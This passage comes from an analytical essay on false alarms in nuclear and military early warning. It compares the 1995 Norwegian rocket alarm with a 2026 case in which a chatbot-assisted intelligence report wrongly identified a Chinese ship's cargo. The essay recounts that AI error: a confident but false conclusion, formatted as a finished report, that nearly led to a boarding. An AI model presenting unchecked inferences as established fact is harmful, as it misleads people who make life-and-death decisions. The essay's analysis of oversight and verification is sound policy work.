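They illustrate this with an imagined military exercise in which AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparations. The Russian alarm of 1995 also began with a correct detection.

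The evidence for psychic numbing is good. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked American survey respondents about a nuclear strike that would save 20,000 American troops in a hypothetical war with Iran. Scientific American reports that about 56 per cent approved when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic and four colleagues, repeated and extended the study with nearly 3,000 American adults. Of those who saw only the smaller strike, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing a ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who saw only the larger one. Support was only about an eighth lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people.

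When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for killing two million dropped to 5.1 per cent, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40 per cent. The Nuclear Biscuit showed that adding "do not launch" to a list of options encourages restraint. Adding a more terrible strike may have the opposite effect, by making a lesser one look moderate and so easier to choose.

Participants in these surveys had accurate figures, so better information alone would not have corrected their judgement. This is the strongest part of Slovic and Lin's argument. But the respondents were deciding whether to start a nuclear war to end a conventional one, and they had no alarm to assess. No AI took part either, so the surveys show that the weaknesses exist but not that AI magnifies them.

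The aircraft experiment comes closer to testing that, and its effects were modest. An AI adviser influenced people about as much as a human one did. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions on the use of force. The language models' behaviour in games makes this plausible, but nobody in those games was acting on the models' advice.

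The claim about floods of information has the least experimental support, because none of these studies varied how much information people received. Accounts of the Nuclear Biscuit hint at both too much information and too little. A New York Times report, quoted by Princeton's SGS, described a "head-spinning flow of data", while Weiner told The Guardian that participants wished they knew more and felt pressure to decide anyway. People can have too much data and still lack what they need, as the Russian officers did if they were watching a radar track without having seen Norway's letter. AI could also reduce the flood, as the American filter for false missile tracks is meant to do. Slovic and Lin's argument is strongest against software that adds interpretations, and it gives no reason to oppose software that removes worthless reports.

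### How well volunteers and chatbots stand in for a duty officer

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that they saw no reason to expect such people to do it differently from anyone else. That may be true of looking at a picture for seven seconds, but it is less convincing for a warning officer, who has trained for the task, has seen hundreds of harmless detections and may face a reprimand for a mistake. Experience of false alarms should make an officer more sceptical than a volunteer, while fear of missing an attack may have the opposite effect.

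There is some evidence that officials and the public see automation differently. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on nuclear threats, not warnings, with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons, in some versions through an automated system. The automated threats were somewhat more credible or effective, though the evidence was inconsistent. Members of the public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the MPs did not. There are only 650 MPs, so their sample was necessarily small and may have missed a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a survey of citizens predicts what their leaders think.

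Officers in different countries may also fear different mistakes. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that a warning system will miss a real attack. An experiment on American students is weak evidence of how a crew would act if its commanders had taught it that missing an attack is the greater danger.

Chatbots are poor substitutes for people in these experiments because they have no careers to lose and their deadlines are only text in a prompt. They can reasonably stand in for other chatbots, and if a general staff used a language model to draft its summaries, experiments on that model in a simulated alarm would be direct evidence about part of the system.

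Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold outside the laboratory than its raw totals. We can probably learn little about presidents from the two-thirds of participants who launched in virtual reality. The finding that people choose differently when "no launch" is a listed option comes from comparing people in otherwise similar conditions, and there is no obvious reason a president would be immune to that effect.

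A closer test of the 1995 problem would use serving officers on ordinary shifts. They would see a long run of harmless detections, then one large rocket rising from an unexpected place. Every crew would have a launch notice among its papers. Some crews would work from the radar track alone, while others would also have a classifier that labelled the track "ballistic missile, 98 per cent". Researchers would record how many crews looked for the notice and how long they took. Armed forces already run drills for warning crews, so they have the equipment, but they have little reason to publish results showing that their officers trusted an incorrect classification.

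## Errors in military systems already using automation or AI

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, armed US personnel prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report, which an analyst had written with the help of a chatbot, was wrong. The people who acted on the mistake were trained and had real weapons, unlike volunteers in an experiment, who have nothing to lose by believing a machine. Armed forces made similar mistakes with older automated systems, in some cases with only minutes to decide, as in the 1995 rocket incident.

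### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They cited four unnamed people who knew about it.

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up this result in the usual report format, and the report then spread through the military.

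The formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong answer. People who read a chatbot's reply in a chat window know where it came from and may want to check it, but this reply was laid out like an ordinary intelligence report. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot that got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the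 analyst with finding the error, apparently misreading CNN's sentence, in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials examined it.

It is unclear why those officials looked again. If American forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on luck, as it partly did with Petrov in 1983. CNN's sources said the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, though an officer can recheck the original intelligence without any rule about AI.

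CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A government system built for analysts might have shown which document supported each statement, in which case the analyst ignored a safeguard. A general-purpose chatbot might not have given the analyst any sources to check.

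CNN's sources also do not say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot produced a conclusion with no basis in its sources. The chatbot could instead have misread an ambiguous item on a manifest, such as a pump or metal tube that might serve a nuclear programme or an ordinary factory. An analyst can catch an invented statement by checking the original documents. A misreading is harder to catch because the document does mention the pump, and an analyst would need to know about pumps to doubt the conclusion.

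#### What officials have said

Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, which distributed the report, answered CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to open the matter to their inspectors general, who investigate misconduct and failures inside government departments. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" and to public reports. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than he could write. But a letter based on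 press reports does not confirm them, and all the later articles about the ship also go back to CNN. The evidence for the episode is therefore the word of four anonymous people, compared with the single witness who claimed firsthand that Yeltsin's briefcase came on. But the four may share a motive, since officials who worry about how fast the military is adopting AI would be especially likely to call a journalist.

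One of the four said that the report "almost started a war". This is a judgement about what China would have done, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In the summer of 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if the crew had resisted, but a diplomatic crisis was still much more likely than a war.

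The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies could make this mistake without AI. The chatbot may have made it easier by letting one analyst combine several kinds of intelligence and write a finished report without involving a colleague who might have objected. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026, The Intercept) stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. A person chose the question, read the answer and sent the report.

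### The ship and the rocket, link by link

| Link in the chain | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | An accurate radar track of a real rocket | Intelligence about a real ship's manifest |
| Missing context | Norway's launch notice | The fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Where a guess became a statement | At the radar station, as "ballistic missile" | At the analyst's desk, as nuclear components |
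| What the forces did | Disputed; perhaps a higher state of alert | Aircraft took off and a boarding team prepared |
| What exposed the error | Further tracking of the rocket | Officials examined the basis of the report |
| Time until correction | Half an hour at most | Probably hours or days |
| Who could stop it | Duty officers at several headquarters, then the leadership | The analyst, any reader with access to the sources, the commanders |

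In both cases, the false report was about something real, so the ship is more like a misidentified object than a spurious signal. More sensors would not have settled either question. A second satellite photograph of the Chinese ship would have confirmed that it was there but would not have shown what was in its containers.

Different context was missing in the two cases. The Norwegian notice had to pass from one office to another to be of any use. In 2026, the report's readers needed to know how the analyst had reached the conclusion. The analyst could have told them, in one sentence of the report itself, that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from the manifest and nobody had checked.

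The uncertainty also disappeared at an earlier stage in 2026 than in 1995. The Russian radar crew called the rocket a ballistic missile but admitted that they could not tell which type, so a headquarters could see that its information was incomplete. The chatbot's identification had apparently become a firm statement before anyone but the analyst saw it.

The mixture of sources could have hidden the problem further. Intelligence officers trust a claim more if a public record and an intercepted message both support it. A reader who saw that the report used both public and classified material might have thought that each independently supported the chatbot's conclusion, when neither source on its own may have mentioned nuclear components. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the remedy for hallucinations is the traditional habit of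 checking several sources. This works only if people compare the sources themselves instead of relying on a chatbot to combine them.

The rocket's fall into the sea would have exposed the Russian error in any case. The ship would have looked and sailed the same whatever it carried, so to expose the error about its cargo, someone had to re-examine the intelligence or sailors had to open the cargo.

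This bears on one of the main arguments for AI in early warning, that it would give leaders more time. American officers had far more time to check the ship than any president would have to check a missile alarm, because planning a boarding and sending up aircraft takes at least hours. Nobody caught the error for most of that time, apparently because nobody thought there was anything to check. Extra time helps only if people use it to examine the evidence, and a polished report gives them less reason to do so.

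The people who could have refused were also in different positions. A Russian duty officer could compare the alarm with a radar screen, but had little time and good reason to fear a reprimand. Readers of the report about the ship had more time and could ask questions without risking the country's defence, but most of them probably saw only the finished text. The ship was in the Middle East, outside the area of the Pacific command that distributed the report, so the officers planning the boarding may not have known the analyst or had an easy way to ask about the sources. The officials who stopped the boarding checked the evidence behind the report, as American officers had checked the evidence behind NORAD's display in November 1979, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

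Several differences limit the comparison. The report about the ship was not a warning of a nuclear attack, and no rule required a decision on it within minutes. Commanders can call back a boarding team until it is on deck, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. Nuclear components on a cargo ship also pose no immediate danger, so waiting another day would have done little harm.

Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI outside the nuclear command system, in conventional sensors and intelligence, can also give false confidence to people who make nuclear decisions. In the earlier single-sensor example, an alarm in calm times meant an attack about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a false intelligence report persuaded the officers on duty that an attack was ten times as likely, they would put the chance at about 1 per cent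 after the same alarm, though nothing about the sensor or the enemy had changed. An AI error in a routine report could therefore make a later missile alarm more dangerous by changing what officers believe before it sounds, and officers examining the radar data would find nothing wrong with it.

### When the crew has minutes

Crews who defend ships and air bases work with deadlines closer to those of missile warning, and they have automated systems that classify what the radar detects.

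#### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on the airliner. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks on shared displays and can control the ship's missiles.

The equipment correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, and one operator had associated a military code with the flight, probably by picking up a signal from another aircraft there.

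A sailor on the USS Vincennes checked a timetable of commercial flights but did not find the airliner, which had taken off 27 minutes late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain heard him but was not persuaded. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but he did not intervene before the Vincennes fired its missiles, about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

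The timetable could have identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, much as the Norwegian notice might have identified the rocket in 1995. The crew had it at hand, but a sailor under stress had to match a printed schedule to a late flight, and the check failed. Software that compared the track with scheduled flights and allowed for delays could have done this better. The Norwegian notice was too broad for a reliable check, since almost any launch in those weeks would have matched its dates.

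The Navy's investigators attributed much of the error to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to the attack they expect. The crew had reason to expect one because, fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence. The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. They misjudged the aircraft even though the sensor data were accurate. Presenting the same data more clearly might have helped prevent the error, and modern decision support could do this.

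#### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew accepted the classification. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no data link to other units that might have known the aircraft was friendly.

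British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Its designers had written them to cover many such missiles from around the world, rather than only the few that Iraq might have. The Russian software at Olenegorsk probably had similarly broad criteria.

Ten days later, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. In experiments, members of the public have relied only modestly on a machine's advice. Patriot crews had far more reason to rely on it, because they had trained for massive missile attacks that would leave them no time to do otherwise.

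Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 2003 Iraq war, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at the places Patriot defended. A new object on a battery's screen was therefore far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft within two weeks, killing three allied airmen. That is about one loss for every 20,000 sorties, so engineers who tested the software on a few hundred flights would probably not have seen the problem.

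#### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also had an Aegis system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked American ships with dozens of missiles in the preceding months. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the Navy's investigation found that the ship fired two missiles at two friendly jets within about a minute. The first missile hit, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. The crew also targeted a third jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

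The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the aircraft carrier's strike group. The officer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others were treating as an incoming cruise missile. Soon afterwards someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain, the officer directing the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Meanwhile, word of a possible mistake was spreading. By then the cruiser had fired both missiles, so the delay probably made little difference to the two jets, but it would have mattered a great deal if the crew had fired at the third.

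Forces may keep acting on a false missile alarm after somebody recognises the mistake, as American bomber crews did in June 1980, though accounts of such alarms usually end at that recognition. AI that recognised mistakes faster would shorten the first part of an alarm, but someone would still need the authority and confidence to cancel actions already under way. On the Gettysburg's network, a legal officer could see the friendly markings, but neither that observation nor the call from the air led promptly to a cease-fire.

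### Outdated data at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. The American military, which was using a Palantir system called Maven to combine intelligence and help staff choose targets, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

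Newsweek cites US officials who blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. This is the detail most like the 1995 incident, because somebody had written down the right information but it did not stop the people who carried out the strike.

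Whether AI contributed is in dispute. The senators' letter refers to reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The platform reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that it also delayed a related intelligence review. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

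If an old record caused the error at Minab, people could have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. By the American government's account, the planners were targeting a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to the site. China has never accepted that explanation, but if it is true, the failure was much like the one officials describe at Minab.

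AI could have made such a failure more likely by speeding up the work. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and staff who rely on a system to produce them that fast may check each one less carefully. But that pace does not rule out proper checks. About 125 people working eight-hour shifts could give every target an hour of checking, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets long before the war began.

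Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, the military adopted faster tools after it had lost many of the people who could question their results. Podvig worried that operators would lose the habit of doubting a good machine, but the problem at Minab may have been that there were too few operators.

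The senators cite both Minab and the Chinese ship in their letter, but the two errors may have quite different causes. A chatbot that misidentifies cargo adds an error that was not in the intelligence, while a targeting system with old data passes on one that was already there. Better models should reduce the first kind of error. They can reduce the second only if they have newer information to compare with the record, or if the designers make them flag records that nobody has updated for years.

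### The errors nobody reports

The public cases probably make AI look worse than a full count would, because investigators and journalists look at cases that went badly wrong or nearly did. If an analyst notices that a chatbot has confused two ships, the error goes unrecorded. The same is true when software catches a person's error, for example by flagging that coordinates do not match a building's name, and such cases are unlikely to reach the press.

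The public record can also understate the number of errors. A strike on the wrong warehouse may never reach the press, and the officers responsible may not learn that they were wrong. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the Chinese ship had happened before, but those incidents are not publicly documented. The senators therefore asked investigators to look for other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting that the government had not disclosed.

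A single known near miss gives almost no information about how reliable the software is. Suppose analysts write 10,000 reports a year with AI, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and colleagues catch nine errors out of ten. One error a year will get through. One would also get through if analysts wrote a million reports, one in 100,000 contained a serious error, and colleagues were equally careful. The software would then be a hundred times more reliable, but newspaper readers would see no difference. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, is to give three million civilian and military personnel AI models at all classification levels, so the number of reports could grow quickly while the rate of errors falls.

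To judge whether AI makes errors more common, an investigator would also need to know how often analysts make errors without it. The *Yinhe* and Belgrade embassy cases show that they do, but two famous failures don't establish a rate. Inspectors general, who would have access to classified material that outside researchers lack, could take random samples of reports written with and without AI, check both against the original sources, and count the errors.

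Even an accurate error rate for cargo reports would not apply to missile warning. Analysts write cargo reports every day, and somebody can often check later what a ship was carrying, but serious missile alarms are too rare to provide a similar sample. The cases are better evidence of how errors get past people than of how often they occur. Training officers simply to trust the machine less would have helped in Kuwait, where a crew believed a wrong display, but could have made things worse on the Vincennes, where the crew disbelieved a correct one.

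## Rules and procedures meant to catch false alarms

Norway broke no rule when it launched its research rocket in January 1995, and it told Russia more than it had to. Governments have since written new rules on announcing launches and, more recently, promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. Considering what each measure would have changed in 1995 shows which part of the warning process it could fix.

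### The rules on launch notices in 1995

The main rule at the time was an agreement the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988. Its text, published by the U.S. State Department, requires each side to tell the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and remains valid for four days. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow.

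The agreement did not cover the Norwegian launch, because Norway was not a party and a sounding rocket is not a strategic missile. The START I arms treaty, which came into force seven weeks before the launch, extended the duty to notify to strategic missiles that carry instruments into space, but the Black Brant's booster came from a naval air-defence missile, not a strategic one. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement applied only to missiles flying towards the other country, and this rocket flew north.

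Norway signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on incidents at sea in 1990, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026). Such agreements generally commit the parties to warn ships and aircraft away from dangerous areas. But the warning need not identify the hazard, so a Russian officer who read such a warning might not have known to expect a rocket.

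Norway's diplomatic note named the type of rocket and gave the launch site, the impact areas and the possible dates, which is at least as much as the 1988 agreement requires. Its weaknesses were the long launch window and the route by which the note was sent. A notice under the 1988 agreement covers four days, whereas Norway's covered 27 mornings. If Norway had announced four mornings at a time, an officer would have put the chance of a launch in any one hour of the window at up to one in 28, instead of one in 189. But the scientists were waiting for the right conditions and might have had to send seven notices.

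Norway gave its letter to the embassies in Oslo and asked for no reply. The staff of the two risk reduction centres, by contrast, contact each other every two hours to test their line (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The Russian centre belongs to the defence ministry, so a notice sent through it would have bypassed the foreign ministry, where, by one account, the letter got stuck. By another account, the military lost the letter. In that case, a better line to Moscow would not have helped, because officers there still had to inform the radar station.

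The 1988 agreement has the best record of any measure discussed here. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it came into force. Russia said in 2023 that it was still sending notices even though it had stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It also notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and neither government has publicly accused the other of ending the notices. This is good evidence that the two sides comply, but nobody can count the false alarms the notices prevented. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the contribution of the centres, which they defend, is hard to measure.

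### The data centre that never opened

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The main American and Russian response to the 1995 alarm was broad. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to share early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The center's stated aims included preventing a missile launch "caused by such false warning", according to the text printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000).

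Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to run the centre around the clock. Each side would report the launches that its satellites and radars detected, in near real time if possible. A report on a ballistic missile would give the time and area of launch, the direction, the general class of missile and the expected time and place of impact.

If the centre had existed in January 1995, it would probably have shortened the alert. American satellites could probably have detected the rocket's exhaust, and an American officer could have told a Russian colleague in the same building that the rocket had taken off from land in northern Norway, which would have made a submarine attack much less plausible. But the duty to report other countries' launches covered only ballistic missiles and space launchers, and strictly speaking a research rocket is neither, so the American officer might have had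 to volunteer the information. The two sides also agreed not to reveal which sensor a report came from, so the Russian officer could not have judged whether it was independent of other reports.

A second agreement, in December 2000, dealt with the gap more directly. *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) reports a Pentagon official as saying that the 1995 incident was one of the main reasons for negotiating it. The two countries would announce most space launches and any launch of a ballistic missile that flew farther or higher than 500 kilometres. Al Bawaba's *US-Russian Accord to Prevent Mistaken Firing of Missiles* adds that the system would include sounding and research rockets. Notices would cover four-day windows. The agreement would not have bound Norway, but the American and Russian foreign ministers, quoted in the Washington File's *Albright,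 Ivanov on Pre-Launch Notification Agreement* (2000), said that they wanted other countries to join.

The two governments never carried out either agreement. The June text barred construction of the centre until they had settled who would be liable for damage, and they argued about liability and taxes for years. Russian officials later said the centre's future also depended on American plans to station ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* in Arms Control Today. The two governments tried again under President Barack Obama, but abandoned the effort after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

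Some specialists doubted that the centre would have worked in any case. According to a story on the Fox News website, Forden argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense, and that Washington should instead help Russia repair its own warning system. Podvig shared this doubt but opposed such repairs. The doubt applies less to January 1995, when relations were good, than to a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

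### The Hague Code and launches from Andøya today

The Hague Code of Conduct, which countries adopted in 2002 to slow the spread of ballistic missiles, has 145 subscribing states, including Norway and Russia. Subscribers promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, with each rocket's general class, launch window, launch area and planned direction. The code is voluntary, and compliance has been uneven. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010, and a diplomat said in The Moscow Times article *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* that Russia would probably resume. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

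China has not joined. In July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile about 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific. The State Department complained that it had received only a few hours' notice, with too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. Analysts at CSIS inferred from the warnings to shipping that China might have planned two tests that day, but they could not tell why only one took place, since such warnings are written to keep ships out of an area and explain little about a test (*China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*, 2026).

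In response, on 11 August a group of countries called for advance notice of long-range missile and space launches to all affected states in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs and the Mission of Norway both published the statement. Its list of launches does not mention research rockets.

Andøya now launches satellites as well. In September 2026 the German company Isar Aerospace reached orbit from there with its Spectrum rocket. The Hague Code calls for advance notice of such launches, sent through Austria, the code's central contact. A United Nations convention requires countries to register objects in orbit, but they do so after the launch, too late to help a radar crew.

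A repeat of the 1995 flight would have less protection. The Hague Code's notice requirement does not mention sounding rockets, so Norway's only firm obligation is to warn ships and aircraft, and it can choose whether to send a diplomatic note as well. Andøya has launched more than 1,200 research rockets since 1962, about half of them since the 1995 alarm, and nobody has publicly reported another such alarm. This suggests that Norway and Russia now handle notices better than the written rules guarantee.

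#### Is there a line between Oslo and Moscow?

Chatham House says that Russia and Norway have no risk reduction centres like those linking Russia and the United States. The public record supports this narrow claim. Norway is not in the list of hotlines that Alberque and colleagues compiled, although NATO, which includes Norway, set up a hotline with Russia in 1997.

Norway and Russia have had some means of contact. Under a NATO-Russian project, centres at Bodø in Norway and Murmansk in Russia shared data on aircraft, and officers practised tracking a hijacked airliner. NATO ended the project in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Norway's military headquarters near Bodø has also had a direct line to Russia's Northern Fleet, and the line stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These arrangements were not designed for launch notices, but an officer could have used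 such a line to ask about an unexplained rocket.

Hotlines help only if officials use them. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines, but India did not use them to alert Pakistan, and it publicly acknowledged the accident two days later.

### Promises of human control over AI

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress also made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

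France and the United Kingdom have promised more broadly to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" means the promise covers the work of a warning officer. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review used similar language, but a later administration can change such a policy without asking Congress.

In its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems that use AI until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

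The UN General Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-weapon state voted for it, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia voted against it. A more general resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Much of the reluctance therefore concerned nuclear weapons specifically.

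General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, but this one has kept the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026. It quotes promises by the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom but none by Russia, whose warning system raised the 1995 alarm. It does not mention early warning by name. The Assembly expressed concern about automation bias, but described it as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, whereas in a warning centre it affects the person reading the screen.

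#### A person decided in 1995 and in 2026

Russia would have kept all these promises on 25 January 1995. A computer may have flagged the radar track, but an officer reported it, others passed it on, and if the alarm reached the Chegets, three people conferred. American forces also had people at every step in 2026, when they nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

In both cases, the people in charge based their decisions on what others had reported to them. Isabelle Williams makes a related objection in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026. She thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if decision-makers rely on AI-written assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

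A stricter rule would require that the person deciding be able to find a mistake using the information available. Petrov had some chance of doing so in 1983 because he knew how unreliable the satellites were. The Russian radar crew, who most likely had not received the launch notice, had less chance, as did the readers of the report about the Chinese ship. To comply, armed forces would have to show leaders who or what identified an object, keep the original data accessible, and give someone the time and authority to check it. Neutral wording on the screen would help only with showing who or what identified the object.

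AI could make a government want to build something like the automatic version of Perimeter, which the Soviet Union never deployed. The existing promises still guard against this by ruling out such a system, although no foreign inspector could easily confirm that a country's software complies with them.

### Fail-safe reviews

Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that AI experts generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced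 AI.

A review could have found the weakness behind the 1995 alarm if it had looked beyond the radar station. Reviewers could have sent a practice notice to the Russian foreign ministry and checked whether it reached Olenegorsk. This test would have been cheap and would have shown which office lost the message. Reviewers who examined only the radar and its software would have found equipment that was working properly.

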